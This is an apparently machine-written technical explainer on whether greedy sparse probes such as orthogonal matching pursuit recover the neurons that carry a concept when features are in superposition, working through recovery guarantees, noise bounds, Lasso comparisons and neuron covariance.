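# Do greedy sparse probes select the right neurons when features are in superposition?

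## What does a greedy sparse probe do, and what counts as choosing the right neurons?

A sparse probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input, such as whether a passage is in French, from the values of a few of the network's neurons. Interpretability researchers use sparse probes to find where a network represents a property. A greedy sparse probe chooses its neurons one at a time, each time adding the one that seems most useful alongside those already chosen. The basic idea dates from the 1950s, and there are theorems about when it finds the correct set. Applying those theorems to a network takes care, partly because networks seem to represent more properties in a layer than the layer has neurons, and partly because "the correct set of neurons" has more than one meaning.

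### Neurons, features and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results form the layer's activation vector, and a *neuron* is one coordinate of that vector.

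*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why coordinates elsewhere in the network don't count as neurons. One could apply any invertible linear map to a vector with no elementwise nonlinearity, such as a word embedding, and undo the map in the next weights. The model would behave identically, but every coordinate would mean something different. An elementwise nonlinearity prevents this, so a single neuron could mean something by itself.

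Running $n$ inputs through the network and recording $d$ neurons gives the activation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. The usual working hypothesis gives each feature a direction in activation space and a strength on each input, so that the activation vector is a weighted sum of directions:

$$x = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_m w_m = Wf$$

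Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the columns of the $d \times m$ matrix $W$ are the feature directions. When $m$ is larger than $d$, the layer is in *superposition*. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons and three features. Each activation vector is a point in the plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. The features are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The first points right, the second up and to the left, and the third down and to the left, so each pair has an inner product of $-1/2$. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, taking the inner product of the activation with each feature vector gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and a ReLU sets the two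 false readings to zero. But if all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no features are active.

Superposition works when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but represented more than two once the features became sparse.

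In the three-arrow picture, neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. Both neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't establish superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features, each on its own neuron, that are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the feature directions are still perpendicular.

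### Why anyone wants only $k$ neurons

A *concept* is a property that a human has labelled, such as a token being a verb or a name belonging to a politician. It may match one of the network's features, several, or none. The list of labels, $y$, has $+1$ where the concept is present and $-1$ where it is absent. A $k$-sparse probe predicts $y$ from a weighted sum of neurons in which at most $k$ weights are nonzero. The probe's *support* is the set of neurons with nonzero weights.

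A probe that uses every neuron in a layer can show that the layer contains information about a concept, but it reveals little about how the layer arranges that information. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) wanted to answer that question in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. A sparse probe identifies particular neurons, so a researcher can read the texts that activate each one, inspect its effect on the output, or switch it off and see how the model's behaviour changes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, add that a probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorise accidental patterns in its training data.

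Choosing the neurons is the difficult part. The largest network in that study, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 16,384 neurons per layer, which allows about $10^{19}$ sets of five. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works for every dataset, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Greedy selection avoids trying every combination of neurons. To choose five, one fits a probe on each neuron alone, keeps the best neuron, fits a probe on that neuron paired with each remaining one, and continues until five are chosen. This takes about 82,000 fits, and the greedy approach can still be impractical when each probe is a neural network. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues count 38,400 separate probes for choosing 50 of the 768 dimensions of BERT, a language model from 2018. They therefore designed a probe based on Gaussian distributions that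 is trained once and can then be evaluated on any subset of dimensions.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit, step by step

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) takes even less compute, because it scores candidates by correlation and refits only once per round. For a probe, it works as follows.

1. Centre and scale. Subtract from each neuron's column its mean over the $n$ inputs, and divide by its standard deviation. (Drop any neuron that never varies.) Centre the labels too, and set the *residual*, the part of the labels still unexplained, equal to the centred labels.
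2. Take the inner product of every neuron's column with the residual.
3. Add the neuron whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
4. Refit by least squares, predicting the labels from all the neurons chosen so far. The weights of earlier choices may change.
5. Subtract the new prediction from the centred labels to get a new residual. Stop if there are $k$ neurons, and otherwise go back to step 2.

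Apart from the standardising, this is the procedure in *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Tropp and Gilbert, 2007). Step 3 compares raw inner products, so without scaling the probe would choose a neuron with a large range for that reason alone. With $\pm 1$ labels, the first round picks the neuron whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept, measured in that neuron's standard deviations.

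The refit in step 4 leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every neuron already chosen, so OMP never picks the same neuron twice (Tropp, 2004, *Greed is Good*). For the same reason, a near-copy of a chosen neuron scores close to zero in the next round.

The simpler approach of scoring each neuron once and keeping the top $k$ differs from OMP mainly in that it ignores correlations between neurons. Suppose the quantity to predict is $2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance. One neuron tracks $a$, another is a near-copy of it, and a third tracks $b$. Ranking once and keeping two neurons selects both copies of $a$ and explains 80% of the variance. OMP selects one copy, then takes $b$ because the other copy adds almost nothing, and so explains all of the variance.

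Ranking is nonetheless common in probing. Gurnee and colleagues tried several one-shot scores, including the difference in class means, and some more computationally demanding methods, but not OMP. They then trained a logistic regression on the selected neurons. Results about OMP therefore don't automatically apply to published sparse probes, many of which chose their neurons another way.

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, distinguish OMP from forward regression, which picks whichever variable most improves the fit after refitting, and warn that some authors call both methods OMP. The two methods pick the same first variable, but their later picks can differ because OMP doesn't adjust a candidate's score for how much of that candidate the chosen variables already explain.

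### Two problems with the same mathematics

OMP takes a vector to explain and a matrix of candidate columns, called the *design matrix*. The columns can represent anything, and Das and Kempe treat choosing predictors for a variable and approximating a signal with a few members of a fixed collection as the same problem. In a network with superposition, two quite different questions fit this form.

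| | Selecting neurons for a concept | Inferring the active features in one input |
|---|---|---|
| Vector to explain | the labels $y$, one per input | the activation vector $x$ of that input |
| Design matrix | $X$, $n$ by $d$ | $W$, $d$ by $m$ |
| One column | one neuron's values across all inputs | one feature's direction across all neurons |
| Answer sought | at most $k$ neurons | the few features with nonzero strength |
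| High coherence means | two neurons rise and fall together across inputs | two feature directions are nearly parallel or nearly opposite |

*Mutual coherence*, in the last row, is the largest absolute correlation between two different columns of the design matrix. For $W$, we use the cosine of the angle between two directions instead of the correlation. Many guarantees for OMP require mutual coherence to be small.

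A sparse probe solves the problem on the left. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies the one on the right. Given the true feature directions, it runs a sparse solver separately on each input to work out which features produced the activations. The compressed-sensing literature, which people often invoke when they discuss superposition, is also mostly about problems like the one on the right. Superposition makes the directions in $W$ overlap, so $W$ is coherent. But the probe works with $X$, so coherence in $W$ doesn't by itself show that greedy probes will have trouble.

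The distinction comes down to columns and rows. With more features than neurons, $W$ has more columns than rows, and its columns cannot all be perpendicular. For directions of length one, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

which for three features in two dimensions gives exactly $1/2$, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. Correlations between neurons depend on the rows of $W$ instead, together with how the features vary. If the features are independent with equal variance $\sigma^2$, and one leaves out the layer's nonlinearity, the covariance matrix of the neurons is $\sigma^2 WW^\top$. For the three arrows,

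$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \tfrac32 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two neurons are uncorrelated, even though every pair of feature directions overlaps. Superposition forces coherence in $W$ but not, by itself, in $X$. Real neurons may well be correlated for other reasons, such as features that occur together, but we would have to measure that.

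### Three meanings of "right"

The right neurons could be the $k$ neurons that best *predict* the concept on the given dataset. A probe optimises for this, but which neurons these are depends heavily on the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the negative examples are mostly random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will do nearly as well as one that responds only to politicians' names.

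The right neurons could instead be those that carry the concept. If the concept matches feature $i$, these are the neurons where the direction $w_i$ has a nonzero entry (or, in a trained network, where exact zeros are rare, an entry above some threshold). If the concept matches no feature, there is no such set for a probe to find. Das and Kempe make a similar distinction between finding a good sparse predictor, which makes sense for any data, and recovering a true sparse solution, which presupposes that one exists. The theorems that guarantee OMP will find the correct set are about recovery.

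The right neurons could also be the ones the network uses, meaning that altering them changes what it goes on to do. However well a neuron predicts a feature, that doesn't show the network uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation, but deleting them one at a time had very little effect on how well the model classified people by those facts. Either the network had computed the fact earlier, or other neurons carried the same information. Shi and colleagues distinguish similar claims on a six-level scale, which requires separate evidence for reading a feature's value, identifying its direction and changing behaviour by intervening on it.

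A greedy probe can go wrong in two separate ways on the path from its data to the neurons that carry a concept.

*Search error* occurs when greedy selection misses the best-predicting set of $k$ units. Suppose the concept's strength is $a + b$. One neuron tracks $a$, another tracks $b$, and a third, polysemantic neuron tracks $a + b + c$, where $c$ is an unrelated feature and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent with equal variance. The third neuron has the highest correlation with the target (0.82, against 0.71 for each of the others), so OMP selects it first. After one more pick, the selected pair explains 75% of the target's variance, while the first two neurons together would have explained all of it.

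*Identification error* occurs when the best-predicting set differs from the units that carry the concept. Suppose the concept is a single feature $f_1$, one neuron tracks $f_1 + f_2$, and a second tracks only $f_2$, with the two features again independent. These two neurons are the best pair, since subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly $f_1$. OMP finds that pair, so there is no search error. But the second neuron carries no information about the concept and is in the probe only because it cancels interference, so it would be wrong to read the support as a list of "$f_1$ neurons".

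A better search algorithm reduces only search error. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues used a solver that can prove its choice is optimal, but they first narrowed the candidates to the 50 neurons with the largest difference in class means, so any proof covers only those 50. Even without that filter, a perfect solver would return the same misleading pair in the $f_1$ example.

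## When is orthogonal matching pursuit guaranteed to find the right set?

Theorems about OMP begin by assuming that a right set exists. The usual model is

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the list of labels, $X$ is the activation matrix, $\beta$ holds one weight per neuron and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Exactly $k$ of the weights are nonzero, and the neurons with those weights form the true support $S$. OMP works from $y$ and $X$ alone, and it succeeds if its first $k$ picks are the $k$ members of $S$.

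Suppose every column of $X$ has mean zero and length one, so the inner product of two columns is their correlation. Suppose also that the columns in $S$ are linearly independent. A *decoy* is any neuron outside $S$. OMP fails if a decoy scores higher than every member of $S$ in some round.

### The exact recovery condition

Without noise, the labels are a weighted sum of the columns in $S$. The residual is such a sum too, for as long as OMP has picked only members of $S$. Tropp used this fact to find out exactly when a decoy can win. Take a decoy $x_j$ and regress it on the columns in $S$ by least squares. The coefficients are

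$$a_j = (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1} X_S^\top x_j$$

where $X_S$ contains only the columns in $S$. The *exact recovery condition* requires the absolute values of these coefficients to sum to less than one for every decoy:

$$M = \max_{j \notin S} \sum_{i \in S} |a_{ji}| < 1$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $r$ be the residual after some number of correct picks. Since $r$ is a combination of the columns in $S$, the part of $x_j$ that is perpendicular to those columns contributes nothing to the inner product $x_j^\top r$. The remaining part is $\sum_i a_{ji} x_i$, so

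$$x_j^\top r = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ji}\,(x_i^\top r)$$

The decoy's score is therefore a weighted sum of the true neurons' scores. It can be at most $\sum_i |a_{ji}|$ times the largest of them, which gives

$$\frac{\max_{j \notin S} |x_j^\top r|}{\max_{i \in S} |x_i^\top r|} \le M < 1$$

So the next pick also comes from $S$. Since OMP never repeats a pick, it has all of $S$ after $k$ rounds.

The proof does not depend on the sizes or signs of the weights, so if $M < 1$, OMP will find $S$ for every concept that is a weighted sum of those $k$ neurons.

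No weaker condition guarantees this. Suppose the absolute values of some decoy's coefficients sum to one or more. Then there is a label vector, built from the columns in $S$, whose inner product with each $x_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of $a_{ji}$. In the first round, every true neuron scores 1 and the decoy scores $\sum_i |a_{ji}|$, which is at least 1, so the decoy wins or ties. Tropp counts a tie as a failure. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the condition as necessary and sufficient for recovery in exactly $k$ rounds.

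The same condition is also necessary and sufficient for forward regression, the greedy method that refits before it scores each candidate, according to *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (2019). When the condition holds, plain matching pursuit, which skips the refit, also picks only neurons in $S$, but it may pick the same neuron repeatedly and so need more than $k$ rounds.

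### An example with three neurons

Suppose the label is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, and a decoy $x_3$ has correlation $c > 0$ with each of them. (The largest possible $c$ is about 0.71.) Regressing the decoy on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives a coefficient of $c$ on each. The exact recovery condition requires these coefficients to sum to less than 1, so it holds when $c < 1/2$.

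The first round of OMP confirms this, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score 1 and the decoy scores $2c$. OMP picks the decoy when $c$ is above 1/2, because the decoy correlates with both parts of the label while each true neuron correlates with only one. The earlier example of search error, in which a polysemantic neuron tracked $a + b + c$, has the same structure, with a correlation of 0.58.

With $c = 0.6$, the decoy scores 1.2 and OMP picks it first. OMP then picks one of the true neurons, and the resulting pair explains 78% of the label's variance. A third round would add the other true neuron, and the refit would give the decoy a weight of exactly zero. A probe limited to two neurons stops before that round. *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* makes the general point that when the exact recovery condition fails, OMP can't recover some signals in $k$ rounds but may still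 recover them later.

Once $c$ is above 1/2, whether OMP succeeds depends on the label's weights. If the label is $x_1 - x_2$, the decoy's two correlations cancel, so it scores zero and OMP picks the right pair whatever $c$ is. If the label is $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, the first-round scores are 1, 0.5 and $1.5c$, so OMP picks the decoy first only when $c$ is above 2/3. The exact recovery condition guarantees success even for the least favourable weights, so OMP often succeeds when the condition is not met.

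### Mutual coherence

Checking the exact recovery condition requires knowing $S$, the set the researcher is trying to find, and there are far too many possible sets to check them all. Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, requires only the correlation between each pair of neurons, and a layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs.

A bound on $\mu$ implies the exact recovery condition, as follows. Let $v$ be the list of correlations between a decoy and the $k$ members of $S$. Each is at most $\mu$ in size, so their absolute values sum to at most $k\mu$. Write the correlation matrix of the neurons in $S$ as $I + A$, where $A$ holds the correlations between different neurons. Each column of $A$ has $k-1$ nonzero entries at most, none larger than $\mu$. The decoy's regression coefficients satisfy $(I + A)a = v$, or $a = v - Aa$. Taking sums of absolute values on both sides,

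$$\|a\|_1 \le k\mu + (k-1)\mu\,\|a\|_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|a\|_1 \le \frac{k\mu}{1-(k-1)\mu}$$

provided that $(k-1)\mu$ is below one. The right-hand side is less than one exactly when

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

If no two neurons in the layer have a correlation as large as $1/(2k-1)$, OMP finds the right set of neurons for every noiseless concept that depends on $k$ of them. The limit is 1/3 for $k=2$, 1/9 for $k=5$ and 1/19 for $k=10$.

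In the three-neuron example the mutual coherence is $c$, so this condition guarantees success only for $c < 1/3$, although OMP succeeds up to $c = 1/2$. The condition is stricter than this example needs because a bound on $\mu$ also allows $x_1$ and $x_2$ to have a correlation of $-c$ with each other. If they did, the decoy's coefficients would each grow to $c/(1-c)$, and their sum would reach one at $c = 1/3$.

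No better limit is possible using $\mu$ alone. *A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Wang and Shim, 2011) gives an example with $2k$ columns in which every pair has a correlation of $-1/(2k-1)$. For $k = 2$, these are four arrows from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. The arrows sum to zero, so $x_1 + x_2 = -x_3 - x_4$. If the label equals that vector, two supports of size two explain it perfectly, and neither OMP nor any other algorithm can determine which is the true one.

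Mutual coherence has a more practical weakness, which is that it depends on a single pair. One pair of near-duplicate neurons in a layer of thousands makes $\mu$ close to one. Tropp therefore defines the *cumulative coherence* $\mu_1(k)$, the largest total of absolute correlations between one column and $k$ others, and shows that OMP succeeds whenever

$$\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$$

He illustrates it with columns arranged in a sequence, where neighbours have a correlation of 1/5, columns two apart have a correlation of 1/25, and so on. The mutual coherence is 1/5, which guarantees recovery only for supports of at most two columns. But the total correlation of one column with any finite number of others stays below 1/2, so OMP recovers supports of any finite size.

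### The restricted isometry property

A second family of theorems looks at small groups of columns instead of pairs. A matrix has the *restricted isometry property* (RIP) of order $s$ if there is a $\delta$ below one such that

$$(1-\delta)\,\|v\|^2 \le \|Xv\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|v\|^2$$

for every weight vector $v$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. The smallest $\delta$ that works is the restricted isometry constant $\delta_s$. It is zero if every $s$ columns are orthonormal, and it reaches at least one if some $s$ columns are linearly dependent.

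Mo (2015), in *A Sharp Restricted Isometry Constant Bound of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved that OMP recovers every $k$-sparse $\beta$ from noiseless data if

$$\delta_{k+1} < \frac{1}{\sqrt{k+1}}$$

The order is $k+1$ because the proof compares the true support with one incorrect candidate at a time. Earlier papers required $\delta_{k+1}$ to be below $1/(3\sqrt{k})$, then $1/((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{k})$, then $1/(\sqrt{k}+1)$. For $k = 5$, these limits are 0.15, 0.19 and 0.31, compared with 0.41 for Mo's limit.

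Mo also constructed a matrix for each $k$ with $\delta_{k+1}$ exactly at the limit, in which a decoy ties with the true columns in the first round. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2015) note in *A Sharp Condition for Exact Support Recovery With Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* that failing examples exist for every value from the limit up to one. However, the columns in Mo's example have unequal lengths, and standardising them would break the tie in favour of the true ones. For a probe on standardised neurons, the guarantee might therefore hold at slightly higher values of $\delta_{k+1}$. It can't extend above $1/\sqrt{k}$, because a tie occurs at that value when the $k$ true neurons are uncorrelated and a decoy has a correlation of $1/k$ with each.

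Low coherence implies a low restricted isometry constant. In the correlation matrix of any $k+1$ neurons, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to at most $k\mu$, so every eigenvalue is within $k\mu$ of one. This means $\delta_{k+1} \le k\mu$, which is why Shen and Li (2018) describe low coherence as the stronger requirement in *Sparse Signals Recovery from Noisy Measurements by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. The table gives both limits and the coherence at which this inequality is enough to establish Mo's condition.

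| $k$ | Coherence condition: $\mu$ below | RIP condition: $\delta_{k+1}$ below | $\mu$ that ensures the RIP condition: below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.408 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.302 | 0.030 |

The limits in the last column are always smaller than the first set, so someone who knows only $\mu$ should use the coherence condition directly. RIP helps when a few pairs have high correlations and the rest don't. Suppose one pair of neurons in a layer has a correlation of 0.4 and all other pairs have none. Every restricted isometry constant from order two upwards is then 0.4, which is just low enough for $k = 5$, whereas the coherence condition would require a correlation below 0.111. If the pair's correlation were 0.9, the RIP condition would fail as well, but the exact recovery condition would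 still hold for every support, because at most one decoy would have a nonzero coefficient, and it would be 0.9.

In the three-neuron example, the restricted isometry constant of order three is $\sqrt2\,c$, so Mo's theorem applies when $c$ is below 0.41. This threshold lies between those from coherence (1/3) and the exact recovery condition (1/2).

RIP is hard to use on a given dataset because computing the constant directly means examining every set of $k+1$ columns. Cai and Wang (2011) consider both RIP and the exact recovery condition infeasible to verify for a given matrix, so they state most of their results in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise* using coherence.

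### Noise and small weights

Noise changes each neuron's score by a random amount. If the largest change is $N$, noise could lower the best true neuron's score by $N$ and raise a decoy's by $N$, so OMP is sure to pick a true neuron only if the best one's noiseless lead is greater than $2N$. The exact recovery condition guarantees a lead of at least $(1-M)$ times the best true score. That score depends on the weights of the true neurons that OMP hasn't yet picked, so those weights can't be too small.

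Cai and Wang made this precise for independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the coherence condition holds and every nonzero weight satisfies

$$|\beta_i| \ge \frac{2\sigma\sqrt{2(1+\eta)\log d}}{1-(2k-1)\mu}$$

then OMP finds exactly $S$ with probability at least $1 - k/(d^{\eta}\sqrt{2\log d})$. The number $\eta \ge 0$ is a free choice, and a larger one buys more certainty in exchange for requiring larger weights. The $\log d$ appears because the highest of $d$ scores made of pure noise grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d}$. The theorem assumes that OMP stops once no neuron's score exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2(1+\eta)\log d}$, which requires knowing $\sigma$.

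Under the exact recovery condition, the denominator becomes $(1-M)\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the neurons in $S$. This requirement is often much weaker, but computing it requires knowing $S$.

These weights are for columns of length one. A neuron scaled to have a standard deviation of one has length $\sqrt n$, so on that scale the required weight is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. For example, with $d = 16{,}384$, $k = 5$, $n = 10{,}000$ inputs and $\eta = 1$, the chance of failure is less than one in 10,000. If the coherence is 0.06, each of the five neurons needs a weight of at least $0.27\sigma$. At that weight, the five would together explain about 27% of the variance in the labels if they were uncorrelated. If the coherence is 0.10, close to the limit of 0.111, each neuron needs a weight of at least $1.25\sigma$, and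 the five would explain nearly 90%. So when the coherence is just below the limit, the guarantee is useful only for concepts that a few neurons predict almost perfectly.

Most of this requirement reflects a real limitation of OMP, as Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2020) show in *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise*. They first replace the factor of 2 in the numerator with $1 + \sqrt\gamma$, where $k = d^\gamma$. In the example above, that factor is 1.41, though the guaranteed probability of success is lower. They then construct matrices and weights for which OMP fails with probability approaching one, even though the smallest weight is only slightly below the requirement. If $k$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, the weight that suffices and the weight at which their example fails differ only by a factor of $1-\mu$.

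Their failing example is a special construction, but the threshold seems to matter more widely. They simulated supports of size three among 8,192 columns, with 4,096 measurements, for that construction and two more ordinary matrices, one with columns drawn at random from a sphere and one that joined two orthogonal bases. For all three matrices, OMP usually failed when the weights were at the level at which their result predicts failure.

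Cai and Wang prove that if the coherence condition holds but some true weights are below the minimum above, OMP will with high probability pick only true neurons until it has every neuron whose weight is at least $\sqrt k$ times that minimum. After that, it may start to pick decoys. The first few neurons a greedy probe picks can therefore be trustworthy even if the whole support isn't.

Gaussian noise is a fairly benign assumption, since it spreads its energy over all $n$ inputs and little of it lines up with any one neuron. Guarantees that must hold for arbitrary noise are more demanding. Wen and colleagues consider any noise vector of length at most $\epsilon$, and prove that OMP succeeds if $\delta_{k+1}$ satisfies Mo's condition and every nonzero weight exceeds

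$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\sqrt{k+1}\,\delta_{k+1}}$$

They also construct failures with weights just below $\sqrt{1-\delta_{k+1}}\,\epsilon$ over the same denominator, which for $k = 5$ is 2 to 2.6 times smaller.

The required signal also grows with $k$. In *Support Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit in the Presence of Noise* (2015), Wang shows that the squared length of $X\beta$ must be more than $k$ times that of the noise if OMP is to recover every $k$-sparse $\beta$. For example, if all the neurons are uncorrelated and the $k$ true ones have weights of 1, the signal's squared length is $k$. If noise with a squared length slightly greater than 1 points exactly along a decoy, the decoy scores higher than any true neuron. With five true neurons, the signal must make up more than 83% of the total squared length to rule this out. Wang also proves that OMP can still find all but a small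 fraction of the support when the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't grow with $k$, provided that the restricted isometry constants are small enough.

### How the Lasso compares

The best-known alternative to greedy selection is the *Lasso*, which sets all the weights at once by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. Zhao and Yu introduced the *irrepresentable condition* for it in 2006. Using the same regression coefficients $a_{ji}$ as before, it requires

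$$\Big|\sum_{i \in S} a_{ji}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_i)\Big| < 1$$

for every decoy. The exact recovery condition adds up absolute values, whereas this sum allows coefficients to cancel, depending on the signs of the true weights. The largest value it can take over all sign patterns is $\sum_i |a_{ji}|$. So, as Cai and Wang point out, requiring the irrepresentable condition for every sign pattern is the same as requiring the exact recovery condition. Switching from OMP to the Lasso doesn't remove the need for decoys to be poorly explained by the true neurons.

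The two methods can still give different answers for a particular concept. In the three-neuron example with $c = 0.6$, let the label be $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. OMP picks $x_1$ first, because it scores 1 and the decoy scores 0.9, and then picks $x_2$. For the Lasso, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no penalty makes it select exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. The Lasso's condition depends only on the signs of the weights, so unequal weights don't help it.

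Cai and Wang also find that the minimum weight required by their theorem for OMP is much smaller than the one required by Zhao and Yu's theorem for the Lasso. Both theorems give only sufficient conditions, so this doesn't prove that OMP detects smaller weights in practice.

### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

The coherence and RIP theorems are worst-case results. For a given $X$, they guarantee success for every support of size $k$ and, if there is no noise, every choice of weights, which is why their conditions are so strict. An average-case guarantee fixes $\beta$, draws $X$ at random, and gives the probability that OMP succeeds.

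The difference in the amount of data required is large. Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, study matrices with independent Gaussian entries. They prove that OMP finds the support with a probability approaching one if the number of inputs is slightly greater than

$$n = 2k\log(d-k)$$

This improves on the earlier figure of $4k\log d$ from Tropp and Gilbert. For five neurons out of 16,384, the newer formula gives 97 inputs. Amiraz and colleagues quote a bound on the coherence $\mu$ of a matrix whose entries are random signs, and by that bound it takes about 3,900 inputs to be 99% sure that $\mu$ is below 1/9. The average-case count grows in proportion to $k$, while the count from coherence grows in proportion to $k^2$.

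The figure of 97 is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes what happens as both $k$ and $d$ become large and requires the signal-to-noise ratio to grow without limit. Fletcher and Rangan tested the formula on problems with $d = 100$, using the number of inputs the formula gives. OMP failed in 3% to 5% of noiseless trials for most values of $k$. It failed in 15% to 20% of trials when the signal had 100 times the power of the noise.

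Their simulations also show that unequal weights help, as in the three-neuron example. With $k = 20$ and no noise, OMP needed about 136 inputs to reach a 3% failure rate when all the weights were the same size. It needed about 105 when the squared weights varied over a tenfold range, and about 75 when they varied over a hundredfold range. A large weight stands out early, and the refit then removes its influence on later rounds.

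The same number of inputs is known to be both necessary and sufficient for the Lasso in this setting, but Fletcher and Rangan prove only that it is sufficient for OMP.

An average-case guarantee is weaker for any single activation matrix. *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* cautions that one Gaussian matrix can't be relied on to work for all sparse vectors under OMP. Similarly, a researcher who probes the same activations for hundreds of concepts can expect some failures even if the conditions are good. The theorem also assumes that each neuron's activations are independent of every other neuron's, but networks aren't designed to satisfy this assumption.

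### What a guarantee requires

*Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026), which analyses a Bayesian variant of OMP, lists three standard assumptions: a coherence below $1/(2k-1)$, noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a minimum weight proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$. The model $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$ also requires that the response is linear and that $\beta$ has exactly $k$ nonzero entries. This sparsity assumption is strong. Tropp points out that if $k$ is smaller than the dimension of the space, the vectors with an exact $k$-term representation have measure zero, so a randomly chosen vector almost never has one. In a probe, whatever the $k$ neurons fail to explain becomes part of the noise term and must satisfy the noise assumption.

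Coherence depends only on the activations, so a researcher can measure it once per layer. The other four assumptions also depend on the concept. If they fail, OMP may still predict the labels well, but the theorems no longer guarantee that it has found the right neurons.

| Assumption | What the theorems require | What it means for a sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $M < 1$ for the true support, or $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, or $\delta_{k+1} < 1/\sqrt{k+1}$ | No neuron outside the support looks too much like a combination of those inside it |
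| Sparsity | Exactly $k$ nonzero weights, with either $k$ or the noise level known | A small set of neurons carries the concept, and the probe stops at the right size |
| Signal strength | Every nonzero weight is above a minimum that grows with $\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ and with coherence | Each neuron in the set makes a clear contribution of its own |
| Noise | Independent across inputs and unrelated to $X$, with Gaussian or lighter tails | Whatever the $k$ neurons leave unexplained doesn't line up with any other neuron |
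| Linear response | The expected label is a weighted sum of activations | The label rises in proportion to each neuron's activation, although a label takes only two values |

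## Does superposition make neurons too correlated for the guarantees?

In the three-arrow example, the two neurons were uncorrelated even though every pair of feature directions overlapped. In the same simple model, the neurons in a layer of any size can be uncorrelated, however many features the layer represents. Correlations that threaten the guarantees come from other conditions, and real networks seem to meet several of them.

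### The covariance of superposed neurons

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the feature strengths. Since $x = Wf$, subtracting the means gives $x - \bar x = W(f - \bar f)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[W(f-\bar f)(f-\bar f)^\top W^\top\big] = WCW^\top$$

Row $a$ of $W$, written $W_a$, lists how strongly each feature affects neuron $a$. The correlation between neurons $a$ and $b$ is

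$$\rho_{ab} = \frac{W_a C W_b^\top}{\sqrt{(W_a C W_a^\top)(W_b C W_b^\top)}}$$

If the features are independent and have equal variance, $C$ cancels and $\rho_{ab}$ is the cosine of the angle between rows $a$ and $b$ of $W$. There are $d$ rows with $m$ entries each, so all the rows can be perpendicular when features outnumber neurons. If the rows are perpendicular and have equal length, $W$ is a *tight frame*, which means $WW^\top = (m/d)I$ when the feature directions have length one. Every pair of neurons is then uncorrelated, the mutual coherence of $X$ is zero, and the design conditions for OMP hold for every $k$.

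Tight frames arise naturally when a network limits interference. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between feature directions, $m(m-d)/d$, and the arrangements that reach it are exactly the tight frames. So minimizing this overlap also makes the neurons uncorrelated. The triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained toy models are tight frames within the dimensions they occupy.

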